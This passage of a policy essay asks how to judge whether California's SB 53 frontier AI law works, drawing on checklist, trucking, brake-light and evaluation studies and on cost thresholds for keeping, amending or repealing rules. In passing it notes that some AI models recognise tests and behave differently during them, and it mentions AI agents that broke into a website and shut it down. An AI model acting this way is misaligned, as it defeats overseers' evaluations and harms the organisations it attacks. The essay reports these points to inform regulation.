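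From July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Hospitals across the province reported using it in at least 98% of operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that was not statistically significant, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

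If the checklist had cut deaths in Ontario by as much as in the first eight hospitals, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%. A study of this size would easily have detected that, but it could have missed a smaller benefit. The drop from 0.71% to 0.65%, if real, would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which most health ministers would consider worthwhile.

Some hospitals may have reported completing the checklist without fully using it. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) summarises doubts about the reported figures from Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial alongside the study. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. That comparison probably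 overstates the checklist's benefit, since teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is in serious trouble.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who know researchers are watching tend to work more carefully. Nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial when Urbach and colleagues wrote.

### Logging devices that stopped truckers cheating

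The United States limits how many hours truck drivers may work, and for decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the government began requiring nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices instead. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

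*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking firms with large ones. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the large firms were eight that had installed monitoring devices years earlier, so the new federal mandate barely affected them. The study used four million roadside inspections and every crash that firms had to report to the federal government between January 2017 and September 2018.

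The devices worked as designed. Firms with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small firms did not fall relative to those among large firms, and may have risen.

In *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MH&L News article on their early results, the three researchers suggest that faster driving may explain why crashes did not fall. Most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more, so a driver who can no longer work past the hours limit has an incentive to speed up. Compliance improved as enforcement tightened. Inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers before the mandate, 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement. Weekly crashes among these drivers rose by 11.6% from 2017 to 2018, but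 that raw figure partly depends on how much freight they carried. The researchers are more confident that crashes did not fall than that they rose.

Some critics thought the study should have counted crashes caused by fatigue (Lockridge, 2022, *ELD Mandate*). Balthrop answered that such crashes are hard to measure, and that a device showing 20 minutes left in the day gives a driver a strong reason to rush. Steve Bryan, who ran a data firm called Vigillo, found a sharp fall in speeding violations across the industry after strict enforcement began (CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*). His analysis combined all firms and had no comparison group, so it doesn't contradict a rise among the smallest ones.

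FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the Department of Transportation later told Congress it could not separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of pandemic exemptions and other rule changes. Hours violations had fallen, but the department did not know whether the mandate had saved any lives.

### Brake lights that worked, but much less than expected

Since the 1986 model year, new American cars have had to carry a third brake light, mounted high on the centre line at the back. It is meant to help the driver behind notice sooner that the car is slowing. Experiments in the 1970s showed that drivers reacted faster, and larger tests on working vehicles followed. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) describes a test of 5,400 telephone company vehicles, half of them with the extra light, over 55 million miles. The vehicles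 with the light had 53% fewer rear-end collisions in which the driver in front was braking. Together, three such tests implied about 35% fewer rear-end collisions of all kinds.

Kahane and Hertz (1998), of the US traffic safety agency, followed the rule's effects for a decade in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*. The agency's first two evaluations had found reductions of 15% in the summer of 1986 and 11.3% in 1987. Using police records from eight states, Kahane and Hertz estimated that the effect settled at 4.3% from 1989 to 1995, about an eighth of what the tests had suggested. The lights had little or no effect on fatal collisions. They were still well worth their cost, because with lights on every car and light truck, the agency expected at least 58,000 fewer injuries and $655 million less property damage a year, for $206 million in costs.

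Kahane and Hertz suggest that drivers may have paid less attention to the light as it became common. This fits the figures, but they did not test it directly. Part of the gap may also come from a change in who reported the collisions, which was drivers in the early tests and police later.

This case is a problem for both standards. Supporters of the brake light had seen the mechanism work, and they had controlled tests of the outcome, which the outcome-first standard asks for. They were right to adopt the rule but badly wrong about the size of its effect, because tests on a few vehicles, when no others had the light, did not show what would happen once every vehicle had it.

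### Rossi's iron law and later counts

An estimate of how often plausible ideas fail needs to include ordinary ideas. In the 1980s the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law of evaluation", which holds that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. *Peter Rossi* (Labaree, 2024) describes this law and its companions, including the "stainless steel law" that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect.

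In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (2003), Rossi explained that the iron and stainless steel laws came from an impression formed by reading many evaluations, not from a count, and wrote that they "cannot be taken seriously as originally stated". By then Rossi had seen a good number of sound studies with real effects, but still believed that most evaluations found little or nothing and that most were too poorly designed to be credible either way.

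Others have since counted how often this happens. *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013) covers trials funded by the US Department of Education's research arm. IES's *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation Through the i3 Fund* (2024) covers a later grant scheme for promising ideas in schools. Conversable Economist's *Do Randomized Control Trials Support Real World Policy Reforms* (2024) discusses an essay by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who drew on an older survey of criminal-justice trials. The website Straight Talk on Evidence found 13 occasions when the federal government tested an entire national programme, such as Head Start preschools, in a randomised trial.

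| What researchers tested | Number | Clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Education programmes, trials since 2002 | 90 | 11 (12%) |
| The same, leaving out trials with major flaws | 77 | 7 (9%) |
| Education innovation grants | 148 | 39 (26%) |
| Criminal-justice measures | 122 | 29 (24%) |
| Entire federal programmes | 13 | 2 (15%), one of them modest |

The first count is the most relevant here because its compilers counted a training course as a failure if it improved what teachers knew but not what their pupils learned. An appraiser judging by the mechanism might have counted it as a success. The compilers also mention medical reviews which found that later, more definitive trials overturned 50% to 80% of positive results from early-stage studies.

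Selection problems affect all of these rates, but not in the same direction. Researchers often leave disappointing trials unpublished, so the true success rate in criminal justice may be below 24%. The 26% for innovation grants is also generous, because success required only one positive result and no negative ones, and a study that measures several outcomes can get one positive result by luck. Rossi's "zinc law", that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, implies a bias in the other direction. It is partly a joke, but nobody runs a trial of a rule that everyone can see works, so these rates leave out such rules.

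A failed trial doesn't prove that a programme is useless either. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) reports a median Bayes factor of 0.56 across large education trials. A Bayes factor works like the likelihood ratios used earlier, and 0.56 is close enough to 1 that a typical trial settled very little. Averages can also hide successes. Straight Talk on Evidence notes that many federal programmes fund local organisations to spend the money in their own way, so the effects of good and bad projects cancel out. SB 53 has the same structure, because it lets each company design its own framework.

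Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, a reply to Stevenson, objects that the criminal-justice survey ended in 2006 and that dozens of newer trials have found benefits. Those trials show that some interventions work, which Stevenson would presumably accept, but a list of successes doesn't show what share of all the interventions tested succeeded.

### What these rates do to an estimate

The first invented example assumed that four in ten rules worked, and that an appraiser could see the mechanism operating in three-quarters of the rules that worked and a third of those that didn't. The table applies those last two rates to 1,000 rules, but replaces the four in ten with rates from the counts above. The last column assumes a careless appraiser, to whom five in six of the rules that don't work look as if they do.

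| Share of rules that work | Useful rules kept | Useless rules kept | Share of kept rules that work | The same, with a careless appraiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 200 | 60% | 38% |
| 26% | 195 | 247 | 44% | 24% |
| 12% | 90 | 293 | 23% | 11% |

If frontier AI rules are like education programmes, more than half of those that pass the mechanism standard would do nothing, even with a careful appraiser. With a careless appraiser, a rule that passes is no more likely to work than an unexamined one. Careful appraisal is useful because it roughly doubles the odds that a passing rule works, but those odds depend at least as much on the share of all rules that work as on the appraisal.

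The 30% starting estimate used earlier for the framework duty is higher than any figure in the counts. Someone who starts at 20% and then finds a launch that the framework changed should end at about 51% instead of 64%.

### Why it happens

The truckers compensated, not necessarily out of bad intentions, because they still had to deliver the same loads in less time. Scott and colleagues borrowed the idea of "offense displacement" from criminology, where it describes offenders who respond to closer watching by breaking a different law.

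The heart drugs failed because they changed a proxy, irregular heartbeats, without achieving the goal of longer life. People with fewer irregular beats did live longer on average, but a drug can remove a sign of danger without removing the danger, or add a new danger. A proxy that is usually reliable while nobody is trying to change it may stop predicting the goal once somebody does.

Organisations also comply for show. Lockridge describes another trucking scheme that Scott and Balthrop studied, in which firms could ask the regulator to disregard crashes that were not their fault. Firms with more than 5,000 trucks, which had staff to do the paperwork, disputed 763 of their 8,291 crashes (9.2%), while firms with one truck disputed 23 of 15,935 (0.1%). Counting only at-fault crashes made the large firms look 25% safer but did not improve predictions of future crashes.

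In 2012, the organisational sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell named two ways a rule can fail to serve its purpose. In *policy-practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a rule on paper and carries on as before, as some Ontario hospitals may have done. In *means-ends decoupling*, the organisation follows the rule and people's work changes, but the change has little to do with the goal, as with the logging devices. The distinction is close to that between implementation failure and theory failure, but focuses on what happens inside the organisation.

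Bromley and Powell thought that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because outside scrutiny makes it harder to ignore a rule openly. If they are right, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should reduce policy-practice decoupling but not means-ends decoupling. The audits would also make means-ends decoupling harder to spot. Once an auditor checks every year, staff will finish the promised tests whether or not the framework duty works, so passing the earlier hoop test will no longer be evidence that it works.

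### Would a fuller theory have caught the problem?

Defenders of the mechanism standard can reply that most of these appraisals stopped too early. In Ontario, the 98% figure was the hospitals' own report, which is an output. Checking the mechanism would have meant watching in operating theatres to see whether teams paused and talked. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. This suggests that the benefits came more from conversation than from the form.

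The trucking case best supports the defence of judging rules by their mechanisms. A theory that included how drivers would respond to losing income would have predicted the speeding, and any driver could have supplied that missing step. The evidence was also easy to collect. Inspectors were already recording unsafe driving, so the rise was visible within nine months, while the department still could not isolate the effect on safety years later.

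The defence is only half right for the heart drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already associated flecainide with new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. A full theory would therefore have included "the drug does nothing else dangerous to the heart" as an uncertain link. Researchers knew about the risk but not whether it outweighed the benefit, so they ran CAST, which took about 1,500 patients to answer the question. For the brake lights, a thoughtful engineer might have guessed that drivers would get used to them, but could not have predicted from theory whether the effect would settle at 20%, 4% or nothing.

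Hindsight also makes a backfire look easier to predict than it was. Beforehand, anyone can think of many ways a rule might backfire, and most of them won't happen. A fuller theory is mainly useful when it gives an appraiser something to check soon, as it would have with speeding.

### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's use, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from people who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. Extending results from trucking firms to AI companies is harder to justify, because they have much less in common than two groups of heart patients do.

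The success rates are probably the part of this evidence that transfers least well to frontier AI rules, because they mostly come from programmes that try to improve people's education or change their behaviour. Rossi's "brass law" holds that the more such a programme is meant to change individuals, the more likely it is to have no effect. A frontier AI rule is meant to change a few decisions at a few companies that a state can fine or sue. Vital City similarly argues that Stevenson's pessimism does not apply to simpler measures and changes in the law. The third brake light was one of those, and it worked. The early links of a frontier AI rule should therefore hold more often than those of a job-training scheme. The later links, from a safeguard in one product to fewer attacks by determined attackers, look more like the heart drugs, which acted through a system that nobody fully understood.

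Compensation seems very likely to happen in AI too, because AI companies also work to deadlines. Suppose a framework adds three weeks of tests for biological weapons and the launch date doesn't change. The team has to save three weeks elsewhere, perhaps by cutting tests for fraud or for harm to children, which SB 53's frameworks don't have to cover. An appraiser could ask each company how many staff hours it spent on those other tests before and after the law. In trucking, the effect was largest among the small firms that the mandate constrained most, so developers that are behind their competitors deserve more attention than the leaders.

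The problem of disputed crashes also applies to AI, since large developers can afford good lawyers and are the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. As with the trucking firms, a company that gets better at arguing about definitions will look safer without being safer. The proxy problem is arguably worse for AI than for the heart drugs, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

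Researchers discovered the failures above because they had data on 1,498 patients, 215,000 operations or four million inspections. Seven frontier AI developers don't provide a comparable sample, so a rule that made things slightly worse could stay in force for decades with everyone complying.

A rule that works may still work much less well than its supporters expect. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a working rule halves the rate of catastrophes, and each catastrophe then had to cost about $1.4 billion for the rule to break even. If the rule's effect shrank in the same proportion as the brake lights' effect did, it would prevent about 6% of catastrophes instead of half, and each catastrophe would have to cost about $12 billion.

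## Deciding whether to keep, amend or repeal

An appraiser who puts the chance that SB 53's framework duty works at 23%, or at 64%, still hasn't told the legislature how to vote. The right vote also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping a useless rule, and *b* the yearly loss from dropping a useful one, net of what the rule costs. If *p* is the chance that the rule works, repealing it loses *pb* a year on average, and keeping it loses (1 − *p*)*c*. The legislature should therefore keep the rule when:

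*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If *b* is four times *c*, the threshold is 0.20, and a rule with a 23% chance of working is kept. If *b* is only twice *c*, the threshold is 0.33, and the same rule is not kept. A rule with a 64% chance of working is kept in both cases.

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) derives the same formula for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Doctors will prescribe a cheap, safe drug on modest suspicion but want much more certainty before they operate. Likewise, a legislature has reason to require less proof for a four-item reporting form than for a ban on a model.

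### Putting figures on the two costs

Suppose there are 0.07 catastrophes a year across seven companies, as in the earlier invented example, and a rule costs $20 million a year and halves that rate if it works. If the average catastrophe does $5 billion of harm, a working rule prevents $175 million of expected harm a year, so *b* is $155 million and the threshold is 11%. If the average catastrophe does $1 billion of harm, *b* falls to $15 million and the threshold rises to 57%.

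On these figures, a rule at 23% is worth keeping if the average catastrophe costs more than about $2.5 billion, and a rule at 64% if it costs more than about $0.9 billion. Two legislators who vote differently may disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be.

The $20 million is a guess, and the published estimates are not much more reliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for advanced AI developers. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups objected that this was far too low, and the head of a payments firm put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. At that rate, seven developers would spend $4 million to $6 million a year. Rinehart also cites a federal review of 200 such estimates that found one too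 low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of the strictest requirements then under discussion at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. For seven companies that each build one $1 billion model a year, that is $5 million to $94 million a year. The organisation was arguing for stricter rules, and its figures cover models trained with less computing power than SB 53's threshold. The $20 million estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, and it doesn't subtract what the companies would have spent anyway.

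Compliance may also get cheaper, which would lower *c* and the threshold with it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will be able to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and file incident disclosures. But this automation would also let firms produce convincing-looking reports at almost no cost, so an appraiser should trust the paperwork even less.

### When another search would change the vote

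Doctors can also order a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between.

The same reasoning applies to searching for a launch that the framework duty changed. The appraiser's estimate starts at 31%, and the search would move it to 64% or 23%. If *b* is four times *c*, all three figures are above the threshold, so the legislature would keep the rule whatever the result. If *b* is twice *c*, the legislature would drop the rule at 31% but keep it at 64%. The search would then reduce the expected loss by about 0.18*c*, or $3.6 million for each year at stake, and would be worth doing if it cost less than that.

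In the first case, a failed search with full access to company documents would lower the estimate to 10%, below the 20% threshold, and the legislature would drop the rule. Full access is worth about 0.3*c*, or $6 million, while the weaker search was worth nothing.

### A hundred invented rules

A legislature can also ask which standard does better over many votes. Suppose 30 of 100 rules work. An appraiser using the mechanism standard approves 80% of the working rules and 40% of the useless ones. An appraiser using the outcome-first standard approves 10% of the working rules and 2% of the useless ones when data are poor, as they are likely to be for frontier AI. With good data, those figures would be 80% and 5%.

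| Policy | Useful rules kept | Useful rules dropped | Useless rules kept | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70*c* |
| Mechanism standard | 24 | 6 | 28 | 28*c* + 6*b* |
| Outcome-first, poor data | 3 | 27 | 1.4 | 1.4*c* + 27*b* |
| Outcome-first, good data | 24 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5*c* + 6*b* |
| Drop everything | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30*b* |

With poor data, the mechanism standard beats the outcome-first standard when 21*b* is more than 26.6*c*, or when *b* is more than about 1.3 times *c*. With good data, the outcome-first standard is better whatever the values of *b* and *c*, because it drops the same six useful rules as the mechanism standard and keeps far fewer useless ones. Cook's preference for experiments is correct in that case.

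But good data would have to be ready on the day of the vote. If the legislature had to go two years without any of the rules while researchers gathered the data, the outcome-first standard would do better over ten years only if *b* were less than about five times *c*. Good data on catastrophes would take much longer than two years to gather.

The result is quite sensitive to the share of rules that work. If only 12 in 100 do, as in the education trials, *b* has to be about four times *c* before the mechanism standard does better. Even if 30 in 100 work, a careless appraiser who passes five in six of the useless rules raises the break-even ratio of *b* to *c* from 1.3 to 2.7.

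Once *b* is more than seven times *c*, the legislature does best to keep every rule, including those that failed inspection. A failed rule in this example still has a one in eight chance of working, because the appraiser misses some that do. With a $5 billion catastrophe, *b* is nearly eight times *c*. Most people would find it odd to keep a rule that had failed inspection, and reasonably so, since an estimate of *b* that makes every inspection irrelevant is worth rechecking.

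### How long each mistake lasts

The two mistakes probably don't last equally long, though the calculation so far assumes they do. Suppose a useless rule survives for ten years, while a wrongly dropped rule comes back after two. The loss is 280*c* + 12*b* under the mechanism standard and 14*c* + 54*b* under the outcome-first standard with poor data. The break-even ratio of *b* to *c* rises from 1.3 to about 6.3. If the legislature could limit useless rules to three years, the ratio would fall to about 1.9.

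| Years a useless rule lasts | Years before a wrongly dropped rule returns | Mechanism standard wins if *b* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.3*c* |
| 10 | 2 | 6.3*c* |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9*c* |
| 10 | 14 | 0.9*c* |
| 3 | 14 | 0.3*c* |

The three-year limit has to remove useless rules without removing useful ones. If every rule expired after three years and the useful ones took two years to come back, the legislature would go without all 30 useful rules for two years under either standard. The mechanism standard would then lose its advantage, and it would still have kept more useless rules than the outcome standard.

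Lawyers have argued over the same issue in competition law. In 1984 Frank Easterbrook argued that stopping good business conduct does more harm than allowing bad conduct. According to *The Easterbrook Theorem*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, he reasoned that monopoly profits attract new competitors, who limit the damage when a court wrongly lets a monopolist off. No similar pressure corrects a wrong precedent, so it tends to persist. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, rejected the claim that precedents outlast market power and argued that such assumptions bias error-cost analysis, a neutral tool, towards leaving business alone.

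Baker's complaint applies to the table above. Someone who wants SB 53 repealed can assume ten years and two, and someone who wants to keep it can assume three and fourteen. The break-even is 6.3 under the first set of assumptions and 0.3 under the second, though neither person has learned anything about the law.

The two-year figure looks too short for rules against catastrophes, because nothing like a new competitor would correct a mistaken repeal. Companies might keep up the practice voluntarily, but four of the largest have already weakened their pledges to pause. At the rate used above, a legislature that noticed its mistake only when a catastrophe happened would wait 14 years on average. A rejected idea can return quickly, however. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the state enacted SB 53, a narrower law, a year later.

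### Costs missing from the calculation

The two-year estimate also assumes the legislature can restore a repealed rule. At 0.07 catastrophes a year, the chance of at least one during those two years is about 13% without the rule and 7% with a working one, and restoring the rule afterwards would not undo the deaths. Money spent on a useless rule can't be recovered either, but the legislature can stop the spending at any time. Legislators can reasonably give irreversible harm more weight than its average cost in dollars, which raises *b*. Repeal also does a smaller irreversible harm, because companies that stop keeping records can't reconstruct them later.

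False reassurance raises *c*. SB 53's whistleblower protection may be an example, since an engineer who relies on it without being covered is worse off than one who knows they have no protection. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had wanted.

Suppose that a useless rule leads officials and companies to relax other precautions, and that this raises the rate of catastrophes by 5%. At $5 billion per catastrophe, that adds $17.5 million a year to *c*. Suppose also that the useless rule lowers the chance of having a better one in force by ten percentage points, and that the better rule would be worth $155 million a year. That adds another $15.5 million, bringing the total from $20 million to $53 million. The threshold rises from 11% to 25%, so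 a rule at 23% now fails. Opponents of unproven rules are right to insist on these added costs, which in this example exceed the compliance bill.

It is hard to say how much rules like SB 53 crowd out better ones. CSIS found that modest bills became law while stricter ones failed. Crowding out could explain this, but those legislatures might never have passed anything stricter. After the break-in at Hugging Face, California's proposals for tougher rules built on the existing law, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major lab to ask for changes to it. That suggests SB 53 helped the push for tougher rules more than it hindered it, though nobody knows what the legislature would have done that autumn without it.

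Some opponents worry that a mild rule will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this happens only if the information the rule produces persuades policymakers, and that keeping information from a democracy would be a strange goal. I expect many companies will find this unpersuasive, but it is a good answer for a legislator.

Dividing rules into those that work and those that don't is too crude because it ignores the size of their effects. Suzuki's *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) proposes comparing the expected loss with and without a policy across a range of possible effect sizes, instead of counting only false positives and false negatives. For the same $5 billion catastrophe, a rule with a 30% chance of halving the rate prevents $52.5 million of expected harm a year. If that 30% is split into a 10% chance of halving the rate and a 20% chance of cutting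 it by 6%, the shrunken effect modelled on the brake lights, the rule prevents only $21.7 million, barely more than the $20 million it costs. If there is also a 10% chance that the rule raises the rate by 5%, its expected benefit falls below its cost.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the threshold in the formula, so it depends on how bad it would be to keep a useless rule compared with losing a useful one. People often argue about it as a matter of principle instead. Requiring a 50% chance that a rule works implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. Requiring 95% implies that keeping a useless rule is 19 times worse than losing a useful one. Few people would defend that ratio for SB 53, even though some of them would ask for 95%.

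Statisticians have a similar dispute about the conventional 5% significance level, which many readers wrongly take to mean a 95% chance that a rule works. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) argues that cost-benefit calculations are clearly better than fixed thresholds for regulatory and policy decisions. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defends significance tests, partly because expected utility theory, which underlies such calculations, has well-known weaknesses. It also suggests that minimising false positives is often more reasonable than trying to estimate how much harm they do. That may be fair for a scientist deciding what to publish, but a legislator who doesn't estimate the harm still makes an unexamined assumption about its size.

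Instead of deciding yes or no, a legislature can admit that it doesn't know yet and pay for more evidence. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) works out when that is worth the money. Its "A-value" is the highest price at which another study is still worth buying, given the evidence so far. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout, the median A-value was about $3,500, so another study was worth very little for most of the programmes. Only three programmes justified a follow-up study costing $500,000.

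Epanomeritakis and Viviano's method requires an unbiased estimate of a policy's effect, which nobody has for SB 53. It also leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider that reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy, but here it would not be. Two of their points still apply. A failure to find an effect may only mean that the evidence is thin, so it shouldn't automatically count in favor of the status quo. And when more data would be prohibitively expensive, the best choice is whichever option looks better on the available evidence. Applied to rare catastrophes, the outcome-first standard instead requires waiting for more data.

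Who must produce the evidence is a separate question from how much the legislature should require. Companies hold the test logs and launch calendars, so if a rule lapses whenever the state can't show that it works, a company that dislikes the rule has a good reason to withhold its logs. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that organisations cite when they comment on proposed federal AI policy, describes a related danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

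A legislature can deal with this by requiring the companies to hand over the records, while leaving the threshold at the level set by the costs. Officials have the opposite incentive. If an agency can keep its rule alive by making the rule's steps look busy, it will, so it shouldn't be the only body choosing which records to examine.

### When amending beats both

Amending a rule is often better than keeping or repealing it. For the earlier four-link chain in which the changed decision was the weak link, the table shows the average yearly gain from each option compared with repeal, before the cost of amending the rule.

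| Option | Chance the rule works | Gain if *b* = 2*c* | Gain if *b* = 4*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | | 0 | 0 |
| Keep unchanged | 22% | −0.34*c* | 0.10*c* |
| Amend so that compliance is certain | 24% | −0.28*c* | 0.20*c* |
| Amend so that decisions change 60% of the time | 44% | 0.32*c* | 1.20*c* |

If *b* is twice *c*, repeal is better than keeping the rule or enforcing it more strictly. Amending the weak link is better still if the amendment adds less than 0.32*c* a year in costs. In general, an amendment that raises the chance of success by *d* gains *d*(*b* + *c*) a year over leaving the rule alone. It also beats repeal if the new chance of success exceeds the threshold by enough to cover the extra cost.

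Amending works best when the appraiser knows which link failed and the repair is easy to make. California's incident-reporting duty meets both conditions. After the break-in, the estimated chance that the state would learn of serious losses of control through the duty fell to about 5%. Even if *b* is four times *c*, keeping the duty unchanged loses 0.75*c* a year on average, so on that goal alone repeal would be better than doing nothing. If a wider definition brought the chance back to 30%, the duty would gain 0.5*c* a year, and the amendment would mostly involve rewriting a paragraph.

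According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to define a serious incident as conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition might not cover agents that broke into a website and shut it down without reading anything private. The test behind OpenAI's September notices to outside organisations is broader and would cover them, so legislators would do better to copy that test.

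Amending is a poor choice when the theory behind the rule has failed, because the amended rule is really a new rule and needs a new estimate of its chance of working. The people proposing it will tend to be optimistic. If 12% to 26% of plausible programmes turn out to help when researchers test them, a sponsor who promises that an amendment will raise a rule's chance of working from 22% to 44% should have to explain which link in the causal chain it repairs and how.

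Sometimes a legislature repeals and replaces a law in one vote, which is hard to tell from a large amendment. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado did this in May 2026 to its AI law, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms and not with frontier models. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new version. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the same vote as a refinement that shifts the focus from the technology to the real-world results of AI systems. That shift concerns what the law regulates and doesn't mean anyone has evidence of the law's effects. Any months without a working rule matter to the calculation, whether the change is called a repeal or an amendment.

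Reopening a law is also risky because it gives opponents another chance to weaken it. When SB 53 first went through the legislature, lawmakers amended it to narrow its definition of an incident. Suppose an amendment has a 70% chance of raising the framework duty's chance of working to 44%, and a 30% chance of coming out of committee as a weaker law with a 10% chance of working. The average is 34%, which barely clears the threshold when *b* is twice *c* and leaves little room for extra cost.

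That risk is lower in New York, where regulators can fix a rule without a new vote. In California, updated definitions depend on recommendations to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York regulators who found a gap like the one in California's reporting duty might be able to close it under the existing statute, but they could also use that power to loosen the duty quietly.

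## Keeping a rule on condition that evidence is gathered

A legislature can keep a rule on the evidence that its mechanism works and also set a date for reviewing it, which simply keeping, amending or repealing the rule would not do. The legislature states what the rule must achieve by that date and provides for it to lapse or change if it falls short. This gives supporters of the outcome-first standard a test of the rule's outcomes while the public still has the rule.

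The arrangement is only worth the trouble if legislatures don't revisit their decisions unprompted, and the evidence suggests that they mostly don't.

### How long a decision lasts

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford, tracked more than 800 state policies that had gone to a close referendum since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). Measures that won 50.5% of the vote are much like those that won 49.5% on average, so a later difference between the two groups probably comes from the vote itself. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

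Many of the failed proposals later passed, within a few years or decades, and then the gap stopped closing. Advocates do try again after a loss. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that towns where a land conservation proposal barely failed later held about half a referendum more, on average. But Freitas-Groff's data suggest that attention usually moves elsewhere after a vote, so a policy stays in force, or stays unadopted, for reasons that have little to do with what voters currently want. Smaller samples of ordinary legislation showed a similar pattern.

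A useless rule that the legislature keeps for another year under the mechanism standard may therefore still be there in thirty, while a useful rule that it turns down under the outcome-first standard until better evidence arrives may never return. Because both mistakes tend to last, these shares would move the break-even ratio in the earlier duration table only from 1.3 to about 1.7.

Frontier AI rules may be somewhat less likely to persist than other policies. Freitas-Groff found less persistence where public interest was likely to grow after the vote, and interest in AI has grown a great deal since California passed SB 53, though that growth may not continue.

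### How often governments use their own evidence

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists. Most of the trials created a new letter or email, and the rest changed one the city already sent, for example by simplifying a letter about unpaid fines. The cities later used the tested version after 27% of the trials. In similar studies, the figure was between 24% and 54%.

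The trial results had surprisingly little effect on what cities adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. Adoption depended mostly on whether the city already sent such a letter. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they did, but kept sending a letter created for the trial in only 6 of 52. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia, since rewording a letter is easier than setting up a new mailing. The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting everything that worked.

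Supporters of the outcome-first standard assume that a legislature will adopt a useful rule once proof arrives. These cities had proof from their own residents about something as uncontroversial as a letter or an email, and they usually did not act on it. The mechanism standard has the same weakness, because it relies on somebody to drop a rule after an inspection goes badly.

The gap between old and new letters is more encouraging. A reporting duty with a portal, an office and a yearly summary is like a letter that the city already sends, so changing it should be easier than starting again after a repeal. The comparison is loose because laws face opposition that letters don't. Still, it suggests using inertia by deciding in advance what will happen if the evidence is unfavorable and nobody votes.

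### Accelerated approval of drugs

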